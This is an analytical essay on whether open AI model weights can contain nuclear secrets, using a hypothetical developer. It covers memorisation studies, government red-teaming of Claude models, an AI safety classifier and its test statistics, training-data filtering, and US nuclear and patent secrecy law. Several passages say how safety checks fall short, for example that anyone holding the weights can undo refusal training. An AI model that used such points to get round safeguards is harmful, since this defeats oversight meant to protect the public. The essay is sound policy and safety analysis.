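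Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was in its training data. But it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* more or less completely. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. Given only the opening few words, the model produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, another novel in the collection, passages with at least a 1% chance covered less than 0.4% of the text. Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, had memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*.

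Marlow can therefore infer very little about one particular document from a low average. A failed attempt to extract the document doesn't rule out memorisation either. When Cooper and colleagues gave the models longer openings, up to 800 tokens, more memorised text appeared, although some passages never did. They regard their figures as a lower bound.

Repetition in the training data probably explains part of the pattern. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete quotations from the Bible and from a Barack Obama speech that appeared in one of the test books, presumably because they also appeared elsewhere in its training data. If the same holds for nuclear secrets, a model is unlikely to memorise a report that leaked once to an obscure website. It is more likely to memorise one that people have copied all over the internet, but officials would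 also find it harder to justify treating that report as secret.

Someone who has both the secret document and the weights could use this method without generating any answers, by running each passage through the model once. Marlow can't do this because it doesn't have the document, but a government laboratory could if Marlow handed over the weights before release. The method detects only exact wording, so it would miss a model that had learned the content but expressed it differently. It also can't detect a new combination of public facts, because nobody has a text to check the model against.

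### Who can recognise a secret answer

Testing a model for combined facts means asking it questions and judging the answers. Marlow could hire physicists to do this, but without the classification guides they wouldn't know which answers were secret. The large developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a safety report from 2024, says the company used no classified information or Restricted Data when testing the model's nuclear knowledge, and that this limited its assessment of some steps in developing a weapon. Anthropic leaves tests of its models' nuclear knowledge to the government. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4 says that NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

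Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that NNSA experts began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the results.

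In August 2025 Anthropic said it had worked with NNSA and the Department's laboratories to build a classifier, here meaning a program that sorts conversations (unlike the human classifiers who mark documents). After a year of red teaming, NNSA listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated test prompts, ran them through the program and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this cycle to improve the program.

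The prompts were artificial because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. A spokesperson told FedScoop that there were more than 300 prompts (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, that would mean roughly 219 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones. A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The true rate might be far lower, but the test was too small to show that. Real traffic is also very different from the test set, because conversations about nuclear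 matters are rare and most are presumably harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If any of the same prompts were used for both, the scores overstate the classifier's accuracy.

In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about those events, though a further step that summarises several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. On this evidence it seems useful for monitoring a closed model, but it would do little for Marlow, because it wouldn't run on downloaded copies. It also identifies worrying conversations, which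 may not contain any Restricted Data.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if Anthropic had not trained the model on sensitive nuclear material, NNSA's questions might have failed to draw out secrets because the model had none, so the failure wouldn't show that the questions were thorough. In her view, a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, prepares for risks that future models may pose.

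Khlaaf is right about what a negative result proves, but her objection is weaker against the classifier than against the red teaming. NNSA's experts know what a weapons programme needs, so they can choose good indicators even if they learned nothing from Claude. The company doesn't address in its reply whether the tests were thorough, and outsiders can't judge this because neither the questions nor the results are public.

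As of August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic and was still working with NNSA on evaluations. It planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Later public accounts don't appear to add any results. Taking part is voluntary, and Zhang and Henderson worry that informal contacts suit a handful of large companies and leave out smaller ones. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear evaluation procedure. Marlow would need an evaluation quickly, since even the 30 days of early access in the June 2026 executive order would run past its release date.

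### What 300 clean answers would prove

Suppose NNSA does agree to test Marlow's model. Its experts ask 300 independent questions and none of the answers contains a secret. If the true chance of a secret answer is p for each question, the probability of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

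p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. That sounds reassuring for one user with one question, but people may ask a popular open model millions of questions. A rate just under 1% would mean up to about 10,000 secret answers in a million similar queries. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of questions:

| Independent questions with no secret answer | 95% upper limit on the rate | Secret answers possible in a million similar queries |
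| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits. The true rate could be zero, or it could be well within the range that Cooper and colleagues would count as memorisation. If a text comes out once in a thousand attempts, a test of 300 attempts would miss it about 74% of the time.

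Real tests probably won't meet the assumptions behind the table. Three hundred rewordings of the same question aren't independent, so they justify less confidence than 300 different questions. The table also applies only to queries similar to the test questions. A determined user won't choose questions the way the testers did, and someone with the weights can train the model further before querying it. Experts can also miss a secret in an answer, particularly when it lies in the connection between two facts. An automatic system could generate millions of questions, but an expert with the right clearance would still have to judge the difficult answers.

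It's also unclear how often a model must output a secret before its weights file "contains" it. The Act sets no minimum, but there has to be one, because a program that printed random letters would eventually produce every secret. How well a user could recognise the right answer seems more relevant than the raw rate. If a model gives one correct description among a thousand plausible wrong ones, a user who can't tell them apart learns almost nothing. If it gives the correct one half the time, anyone can ask repeatedly and see which answer recurs. A rate of 1% falls between these cases, and a skilled user could exploit it more easily than a novice.

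### Removing the material before training

Since testing can't prove that a secret is absent, a developer might prefer to keep the relevant material out of the training data. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest this can work, although the best results come from subjects other than nuclear technology.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but performed as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which matters for an open release. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers much less protection against a skilled user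 who supplies her own material or connects the model to a search engine.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and its filter had a smaller effect. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size. For their largest models, a developer would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level in medicine with the filtered data as with unfiltered data.

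Filtering training data works best against leaked documents. If officials told a developer to keep a particular text out of the training set, the developer could search for copies and delete them, though the request would reveal that the text was sensitive. Facts that become sensitive when combined are much harder to filter out, because only someone with the classification guides knows which connections matter. The government couldn't safely distribute a filter based on those guides, because anyone could learn what the guides protect by checking what the filter removed.

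A developer could instead delete anything that touches on nuclear engineering. Its model would then be worse at answering questions about power stations, nuclear medicine and arms control, and a capable model might still work out some of the deleted material from general physics. A more promising option would be for NNSA to write a list of subjects to remove that it could share with developers, as it did with the indicators for Anthropic's classifier. The list would have to be vague enough to reveal nothing classified, so developers using it would probably delete a good deal of harmless text as well.

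Marlow's model has already learned from the complete training set. A filter would help only if the company trained a new model from scratch, which it is unlikely to manage in 21 days.

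## Stopping a weights release under the Atomic Energy Act

Suppose the Department of Energy concludes that Marlow's weights file contains Restricted Data, and Marlow still plans to publish it. The Act makes some disclosures a crime and also lets the government ask a judge to stop a disclosure in advance. A prosecution would come too late to stop an open-weight release, so the government would need the judge's order. It can get one only against conduct that would break the Act or a rule made under it, so its case has to start with the offences.

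### The offences and the injunction power

Section 2274 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, fits publication best. It applies to anyone who has, lawfully or not, a document, plan, model or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" and, with a guilty state of mind, communicates it to anyone else. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, so Marlow's staff could commit the offence before anyone downloads the weights, perhaps by starting the upload.

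The word "model" in that list doesn't help the government much, because it comes between "plan" and "instrument" and Congress presumably meant a physical mock-up. The phrase "involving or incorporating" is more useful. A prosecutor could concede that a weights file is mostly grammar and general knowledge and still argue that it incorporates some Restricted Data.

| Section | Who can commit the offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
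| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2274(a), communication | Anyone who has Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Prison for life or any term of years; $100,000 fine |
| 2274(b), communication | Anyone who has Restricted Data | Reason to believe someone will use the data to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years in prison; $50,000 fine |
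| 2275, receipt | Anyone who acquires or tries to acquire Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | The same as for 2274(a) |
| 2277, disclosure by insiders | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and the staff of contractors and licensees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient lacks authorisation | $12,500 fine; no prison term |

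The fines may be higher in practice. A general federal statute allows fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation convicted of a felony, unless Congress has exempted the offence. Congress has not exempted section 2274. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under section 2274 or 2275.

Section 2275 of the U.S. Code, *Receipt of Restricted Data*, has no "reason to believe" version, so someone who downloads Marlow's weights out of curiosity commits no offence under it. The Act also does not make it a crime simply to keep the file. By contrast, section 57 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* forbids anyone to own or possess special nuclear material without a licence. Congress evidently knew how to ban possession, which supports the Department's 1980 statement that Congress had not banned possession of data.

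The people listed in Section 2277 include anyone who has ever been a contractor of any federal agency, which can include a private developer. The text doesn't require the contract to have involved nuclear work. A developer that once sold chatbot subscriptions to the Department of Agriculture would seem to qualify, and the government wouldn't have to prove that anyone expected harm. A court might well confine the section to data that people got through their government work. If it didn't, the government could seek an injunction, which any breach of the Act can support and which would matter far more than the $12,500 fine. Marlow has no federal contracts, but the list includes an engineer there who once served in the Navy.

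Under *42 U.S.C. § 2280*, when the Department judges that someone has broken the Act or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, which the court may grant once the Department has shown that its judgment is correct. The power also covers breaches of regulations, so a judge could in principle enforce Part 1045's duty to seek review before publication by ordering Marlow to submit its file. The government would first have to overcome the House committee's view that it can't impose this duty on private citizens.

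### United States v. Progressive

Only one judge has applied these sections to a private publisher. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the Department a copy to check for technical accuracy. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), officials took two days to conclude that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused, and the government sued.

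Judge Robert Warren held that "communicates, transmits or discloses" in section 2274 includes publishing in a magazine. He found the statute neither too vague nor too broad as applied to this article. He rejected the defendants' argument that everything in the article was already public, because he found concepts in it that he could not find elsewhere. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, supported that finding in an affidavit for the government. Warren concluded that publication would probably violate section 2274(b) and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court's final decision.

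He did not think that Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster by sparing it some blind alleys. The government would rely on this part of the ruling against Marlow. It would need to show only that the model could save a capable programme time, not that a novice could build a weapon with it.

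The First Amendment normally gives publishers very strong protection against prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. Warren held that the article fell within a narrow exception, which the Supreme Court had illustrated in 1931 with wartime troop movements. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This argument is open to question because it could justify almost any restraint if the feared disaster is large enough, however unlikely. Warren also distinguished the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War, partly on the ground that no specific statute had supported the government there. He had no reason to consider whether the First Amendment protects model weights at all.

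Warren didn't want to issue the order. He first offered the parties a panel of five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. They did not agree, and the injunction was in force by 28 March. It lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out similar ideas from public sources. The government then dropped the case. The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), is dated 1 October and consists of the single word "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in November, and Today in CLH's *The Secret That Exploded* reports that independent experts thought it contained no secret.

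The Department has one favourable opinion, Warren's, which is 45 years old and comes from a case the Department abandoned. The ruling was preliminary, and no appeal court reviewed it. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, writes that the opinion continues to provide precedent for future judicial decisions on classification. That is true only in the loose sense that lawyers will quote it, because a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, or even another judge in the same district.

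### Intent and "reason to believe"

Marlow wants people to use its model, and nothing suggests that it wants to injure the United States, so a prosecutor could not use section 2274(a). Section 2274(b) depends instead on what Marlow had reason to expect. That standard is still demanding, because the publisher must have reason to believe that someone "will" use the data in the harmful way, not just that someone "might". In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read very similar words in the espionage law as requiring bad faith. On the other hand, the statute covers an advantage to any foreign nation, friendly or not, and foreign governments would certainly download the weights.

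Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own safety warnings could supply the reason to believe. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it thought the industry was now substantially closer to models that pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A government lawyer would surely quote such a statement, but it seems weak evidence by itself because it concerns a class of future models and several kinds of danger, while section 2274(b) is about particular data. The report from Marlow's tester is much more specific, though the tester hasn't confirmed it.

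A notice from the Department would be stronger still. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having taken the magazine's reason to believe for granted once he found the article harmful. Their reading is fair, since his finding on this was a single sentence, but there was also evidence to support it. Day had acknowledged in his covering letter that the article contained technical information on hydrogen weapon design, and officials had twice told the magazine before the lawsuit that publication would help foreign nations. Erwin Knoll, the editor, said he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country, but Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe the opposite. An honest difference of opinion therefore may not prevent an injunction, though it could well succeed before a jury, which would have to find guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

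The notice would have to give some reasons. If the Department wrote only that the model contained Restricted Data and that releasing it would injure the country, Marlow could reply that the Department had stated a conclusion without grounds. A court that accepted such a letter would be letting the Department create part of the offence just by sending it. But the Department can't explain the secret to people without clearances, so it may not be able to say much more.

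Relying on developers' warnings would also discourage them from giving any. A company that tested its model carefully and published the results would make the government's case easier, while one that did no testing could say it had no reason to believe the release would cause harm.

### Marlow's 21 days

Suppose Marlow sends the Department the tester's page and a copy of the weights on day 1, much as *The Progressive* sent in its article. At the pace of 1979, events would run as follows:

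| Step | *The Progressive*, 1979 | Marlow at the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department receives the material | 27 February | Day 1 |
| Department gives notice that it contains Restricted Data | 1 March | Day 3 |
| Officials meet the publisher and propose changes | 2 March | Day 4 |
| Publisher refuses | 7 March | Day 9 |
| Government sues | 8 March | Day 10 |
| Judge issues a temporary restraining order | 9 March | Day 11 |
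| Planned release | | Day 21 |
| Hearing on the preliminary injunction | 26 March | Day 28 |

The temporary order would come ten days before the release, so the government could lose nine days and still be in time. It would probably need them, because officials in 1979 only had to read an article, while this time they would have to run the model to find out how readily it gives the answer, and a scientist would have to be able to swear to the result. If Marlow didn't hand over the weights, officials would have to obtain them first. Zhang and Henderson note that the Secretary of Energy can subpoena a developer, but Marlow could challenge the subpoena in court, and that alone might use up the three weeks.

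Day 3 is also an optimistic date for the notice. In 1979 the Director of Classification and an assistant secretary made the decision, but under the current rule only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information. The government could sue without their approval by arguing that the data was secret from birth, but a judge would probably ask why the Department hadn't followed its own rule.

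The meeting on day 4 would go worse than the one in 1979. Officials then told the magazine that it could publish most of the article if it changed certain passages, but a weights file has no passages to change. Anyone with the weights could undo training that made the model refuse questions about nuclear weapons, and Marlow has no time to train a replacement on filtered data. The realistic compromise would be for Marlow to postpone the release or keep the model on its own servers.

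If talks failed, the government would file its complaint around day 10, with the important evidence under seal: the page, the prompts that produced it, and statements by weapons scientists on why it matters. In 1979 the magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read the secret filings but could not discuss them with their clients. The editors refused clearances and never saw the filings. This arrangement would hurt Marlow more, because its lawyers would need its engineers to tell them whether the secret came from the model or from a leading question, and the engineers would not be allowed to see the prompts.

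A judge could hear both sides the next day and issue a temporary restraining order. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side consents. If Marlow's order followed the same timetable, it would run from day 11 to day 25, and an extension to day 39 would cover the hearing on day 28. Marlow would miss its release date before any judge had examined the evidence thoroughly.

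At that hearing, the government would have to show that it was likely to win and that the release would do irreparable harm. The judge would also weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. Irreparable harm is easy to show if the secret is real and nobody else can supply it, but much harder if other downloadable models, trained on the same public text, give the same answer. The balance of harms would favour Marlow more than it did the magazine. Warren thought *The Progressive* could make its political argument without the technical details, so the injunction would do it little harm. An order against Marlow would block the whole file, including everything unrelated to weapons.

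Suing would also be risky, because the government would be publicly confirming that a model trained on public text had found something true. People would then have a reason to keep asking other models similar questions.

Suppose an employee posts the weights on a file-sharing site on day 17. If the employee knew of the order, they would be in contempt of court and might also have committed the offence in section 2274(b). The order would bind Marlow, its staff and anyone acting with them who knew of it, but not a stranger who found the file. People in the United States who passed on copies after reading the news might have reason to believe they were helping a foreign nation. Those who only kept a copy would generally be safe, and people abroad would be beyond the court's practical reach.

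An unauthorised disclosure doesn't declassify anything, so the file could still legally be Restricted Data after thousands of people had it, and the order against Marlow could stay in force. But in 1979 the government chose to drop its case after Hansen's letter came out. It would have even less reason to continue here, because a leaked weights file discloses the entire product, whereas Hansen's letter disclosed some ideas about one subject.

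### Keeping a file that is Restricted Data

If the leak never happens and the government wins, Marlow is left with a file that it can't publish and perhaps can't use. Quist explains that the Act requires a security clearance for access to Restricted Data, even for the people who created it. The Department could sponsor Marlow's engineers for clearances, but the background checks usually take months. Applicants would normally have to be American citizens, which would exclude a good part of many AI research teams.

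Marlow would also have to move the weights to storage and computers approved for classified work. An ordinary commercial cloud wouldn't qualify, although the largest providers run separate classified systems for government customers. Cloud services copy files automatically, so the host would have to find and erase the backups as well as the original. If Marlow had encrypted the file and kept the only key, the host could say its staff never had access to the contents. That argument would apply only to stored copies, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The host wouldn't have committed a crime by holding the file, but it would take a legal risk if it gave anyone else a copy after receiving notice.

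Closing the download page might therefore not be enough. If the file is Restricted Data no matter how well Marlow guards it, the company can't run it on uncleared servers, even behind a perfect filter, and would have to shut down its chat service too. Zhang and Henderson's exception for well-filtered models would avoid this, and a judge faced with closing an entire business might find it attractive despite its poor fit with the statute. The Department also has reason to be cautious, since a ruling on Marlow's weights would raise the same question about every comparable model. It could instead classify the tester's page and make no decision about the file.

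The Act's compensation rules don't obviously help Marlow. Section 55 requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes special nuclear material, but a file of numbers isn't nuclear material. Marlow would probably have to rely on the Constitution's general protection against uncompensated takings, and argue that an order not to publish or use the file amounts to a taking.

Earlier versions would be harder to handle than the new file. Suppose forty outside researchers already have test copies of last year's weights, and that version can also produce the page. Keeping the copies is not a crime, but passing them on after a warning could be. The Department would have to persuade each researcher to delete the file without saying what was wrong with it. Customers of the chat service don't have the weights, but some may have saved conversations that include the secret. Officials would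 most likely ask people to delete their copies and rely on goodwill, as they did when *Scientific American* destroyed its printed copies in 1950.

### Whether the Act displaces state AI laws

Zhang and Henderson also think the Act may override parts of state AI laws. Their example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped to create. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act has no savings clause, which would preserve state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information. Lawyers call this field preemption, which means that federal law covers a subject so fully that states can't add their own rules.

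The Act does contain some savings language. Section 2021, the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with States*, divides responsibility for nuclear materials and radiation hazards between the states and the federal regulator. Under subsection (k), nothing in the section stops states from regulating the same activities for purposes other than protection against radiation. This gives a state AI law only limited help, because the subsection restricts the effect of section 2021, which isn't about information, and leaves open how the Restricted Data sections affect state law. So Zhang and Henderson are wrong about the Act as a whole, but right that no clause preserves state rules on nuclear secrets.

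However, the lack of such a clause doesn't by itself displace state law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company argued that the Act overrode Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Six justices rejected the argument but split three and three on the reasons. Justice Gorsuch noted that the Act has no provision expressly displacing state law, and looked for limits on the states in its text and structure. Justice Ginsburg reasoned more narrowly that Virginia could ban mining on private land for any reason because the Act leaves it unregulated. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concludes that the role of a state's motives remains unsettled.

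The older cases support the same conclusion. In *Pacific Gas* (1983), the Court wrote that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", but it still upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. A year later, in *Silkwood*, it allowed punitive damages under state law for the plutonium contamination of a plant worker, even though a federal agency regulated the plant's safety. The liability in SB 1047 is closely analogous. If a state can make a company pay for harm done by plutonium, it can probably do the same for harm done with a model's advice.

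A state couldn't decide which nuclear secrets a developer may publish, because the Act gives that decision to federal officials. Nor could it force a developer to reveal Restricted Data in a public safety report. Federal law would override that demand and leave the rest of the state law in force. Zhang and Henderson's claim therefore seems right for these narrow cases but doubtful for general rules on testing, reporting or liability. It doesn't apply to the parts of those laws that deal with non-nuclear dangers.

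New federal policy threatens state laws more directly. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that New York has copied SB 53, California's later AI transparency law, and that Republicans in Congress want to override such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* describes an executive order of 11 December with a similar aim.

### Capabilities outside the Act

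The phrase "all data" is broad, but the definition of Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects. A model that can break into a power grid or help someone modify a virus falls outside the definition, even if it is far more dangerous than Marlow's. A model that can design a missile also falls outside it, because the Act's definition of an atomic weapon excludes a separable means of delivery. The Department couldn't stop the release of such a model by showing that it also had some trivial nuclear knowledge, unless that knowledge was itself Restricted Data.

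Section 57(b) covers assistance as well as information. It forbids anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. The government might argue that publishing a model able to help foreign enrichment engineers counts as indirect participation. That would be a very broad reading of "indirectly" when the publisher has no contact with the engineers and offers the same file to everyone. The Department's export rules under this section also exclude publicly available information, which further weakens the argument. In any case, the section deals only with nuclear material.

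The government could also use the *Progressive* case to seek an order against a biological AI model. Warren wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute, and he noted a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that recombinant DNA research might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. But he also called the existence of a specific statute the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, and section 2274 has no equivalent for biology or hacking. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but argues that Congress must grant the authority to do so.

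## Using a patent secrecy order against an AI model

The Invention Secrecy Act isn't limited to nuclear subjects, so it could apply to some dangerous models that the Atomic Energy Act misses. But a secrecy order requires a patent application, and Marlow hasn't filed one. Most AI models can't be put under an order for the same reason. The procedure still matters because some developers do patent their training methods, and an order on a method might also restrict the weights it produced.

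### From filing to secrecy order

Staff at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every patent application. *Patent Secrecy Orders* (Maune, 2012) describes a screening list of 22 categories of invention that interest defence agencies. Besides military equipment, the list includes gyroscopes, batteries, efficient solar generators and titanium alloys. The government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists reported on the 2018 figures, so a developer can't easily find out whether AI training methods are on the list.

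The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the work. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to issue a secrecy order when the head of the interested agency believes that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If the invention is private and the Commissioner believes that publication "might" be detrimental, the Commissioner only shows the application to the defence agencies, which include the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, and other departments that the President has designated, such as Homeland Security. The Commissioner issues an order only if one of these agencies concludes that publication "would" be detrimental, and must then do so.

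Neither standard is very demanding. The Federation of American Scientists points out that "detrimental" is a lower threshold than the "damage" that officials must expect before they classify a document. A 2010 Defense Department directive did not define "detrimental" further.

A referral to the agencies also delays the patent office's publication of the application. Under the rules in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the office won't publish an application under security review until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. The applicant can still publish in the United States until an order is issued, a gap that someone in the government had noticed by 1941.

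Very few patent applications lead to a secrecy order. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 of the 600,000 applications the patent office receives each year. Recent totals have mostly been higher, but even the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024 would be about one for every 1,700 applications.

### What an order forbids

USPTO issues three types of order:

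| Type | Used for | What the owner may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Critical technology with military or space uses, under export control | Use and share the data in ways that don't amount to an unlawful export; apply for patents in listed allied countries |
| II | Classified or classifiable data, if the owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share it under the rules for classified information |
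| III | Other cases, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department | Share it with nobody new without written consent, unless an attached permit relaxes the rule |

Marlow has no security agreement, so it would receive a type I or type III order. Even type I, the more lenient of the two, would help Marlow little, because posting a file for anyone in the world to download is hard to reconcile with export control.

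The order applies to the invention in any form, not just to the application. USPTO's notice also covers unpublished details and other material information, and it bars the owner from telling anyone who didn't already know, including the owner's employees. Among people who did already know, the owner must tell American citizens in the United States about the order and its penalties. The owner must not tell foreigners about the order, and must give USPTO their names and addresses and identify what they learned. An AI company with an international staff might have to report some of its engineers without being able to tell them why a project had stopped.

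Examination continues under an order, but USPTO suspends the application once it is ready to become a patent. Each order lasts a year, and the Commissioner must renew it if the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. USPTO describes annual renewal as the normal rule, although the Act still suspends that requirement during national emergencies, and presidents have declared many since 1979.

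Secrecy orders can be renewed for many years. In *Halpern v. United States* (OpenJurist), officials were still refusing in July 1956 to lift the order on a patent application from 1945. Maune mentions rare orders that lasted more than 40 years.

An owner can petition the Commissioner to rescind the order, for instance by showing that earlier publications have made it futile. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the office forwards such petitions to the appropriate defence agency, so the agency that asked for the order will usually decide whether to lift it. If the petition fails, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Act provides no further appeal to a court. The office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure. These numbers are small compared with the total of more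 than 6,000 orders, but most orders cover government-sponsored work, whose owners may have little reason to object.

An owner who breaks an order can lose the patent and all claims against the government based on the invention. The U.S. Code's *Penalty* section also makes it a crime to wilfully disclose the invention while knowing of the order, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The general statute on federal fines could raise the fine, as it can for disclosures of Restricted Data.

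However, the Act doesn't give the government a power to seek injunctions like the one in the Atomic Energy Act. The Justice Department could ask a judge to stop a release under the court's general powers, but it would lack the specific statutory authority that Judge Warren thought so important in the *Progressive* case. If Marlow were willing to risk prosecution, the government might have no reliable way to stop it from uploading the file.

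### The foreign filing licence

The Act also restricts applying for patents abroad. Under section 184 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to apply abroad until six months after filing at home. If a secrecy order is in force, the agency that requested it must agree to any licence. An inventor who applies abroad without a licence normally loses the right to a U.S. patent, and doing so wilfully carries the same criminal penalty as violating a secrecy order. The USPTO can grant a licence retroactively for an honest mistake if the application contains nothing that would justify secrecy.

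The USPTO treats every American patent application as a request for a licence to file abroad. Applicants who want to file abroad sooner, or who have no American application, can petition for faster handling, and the office expects about 7,100 such petitions a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a licence also lets the applicant send technical data abroad to prepare a foreign application without separate export approval.

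None of this applies to an ordinary software release. Uploading a weights file to a foreign server isn't a patent application, so Marlow wouldn't need this licence, though export law might impose its own requirements.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists has published USPTO's yearly counts since before this table begins. The figures through fiscal 2024 come from its *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007), its later reports on fiscal 2011, 2016 and 2018, and its table *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which ends that year. The 2025 figures come from less official sources.

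| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 5,002 | not given | 53 |
| 2011 | 5,241 | 143 | not given |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 49 (40%) |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 (51%) |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 (47%) |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 (48%) |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 (1%) |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 (20%) |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
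| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 (18%) |

*Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about secrecy orders, gives the 2025 total and the number of private orders. bikepaths.vercel.app's *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since its stated date, reports that the government issued 102 new orders and lifted 30. These figures account for the change from the 2024 total to the 2025 total: 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543.

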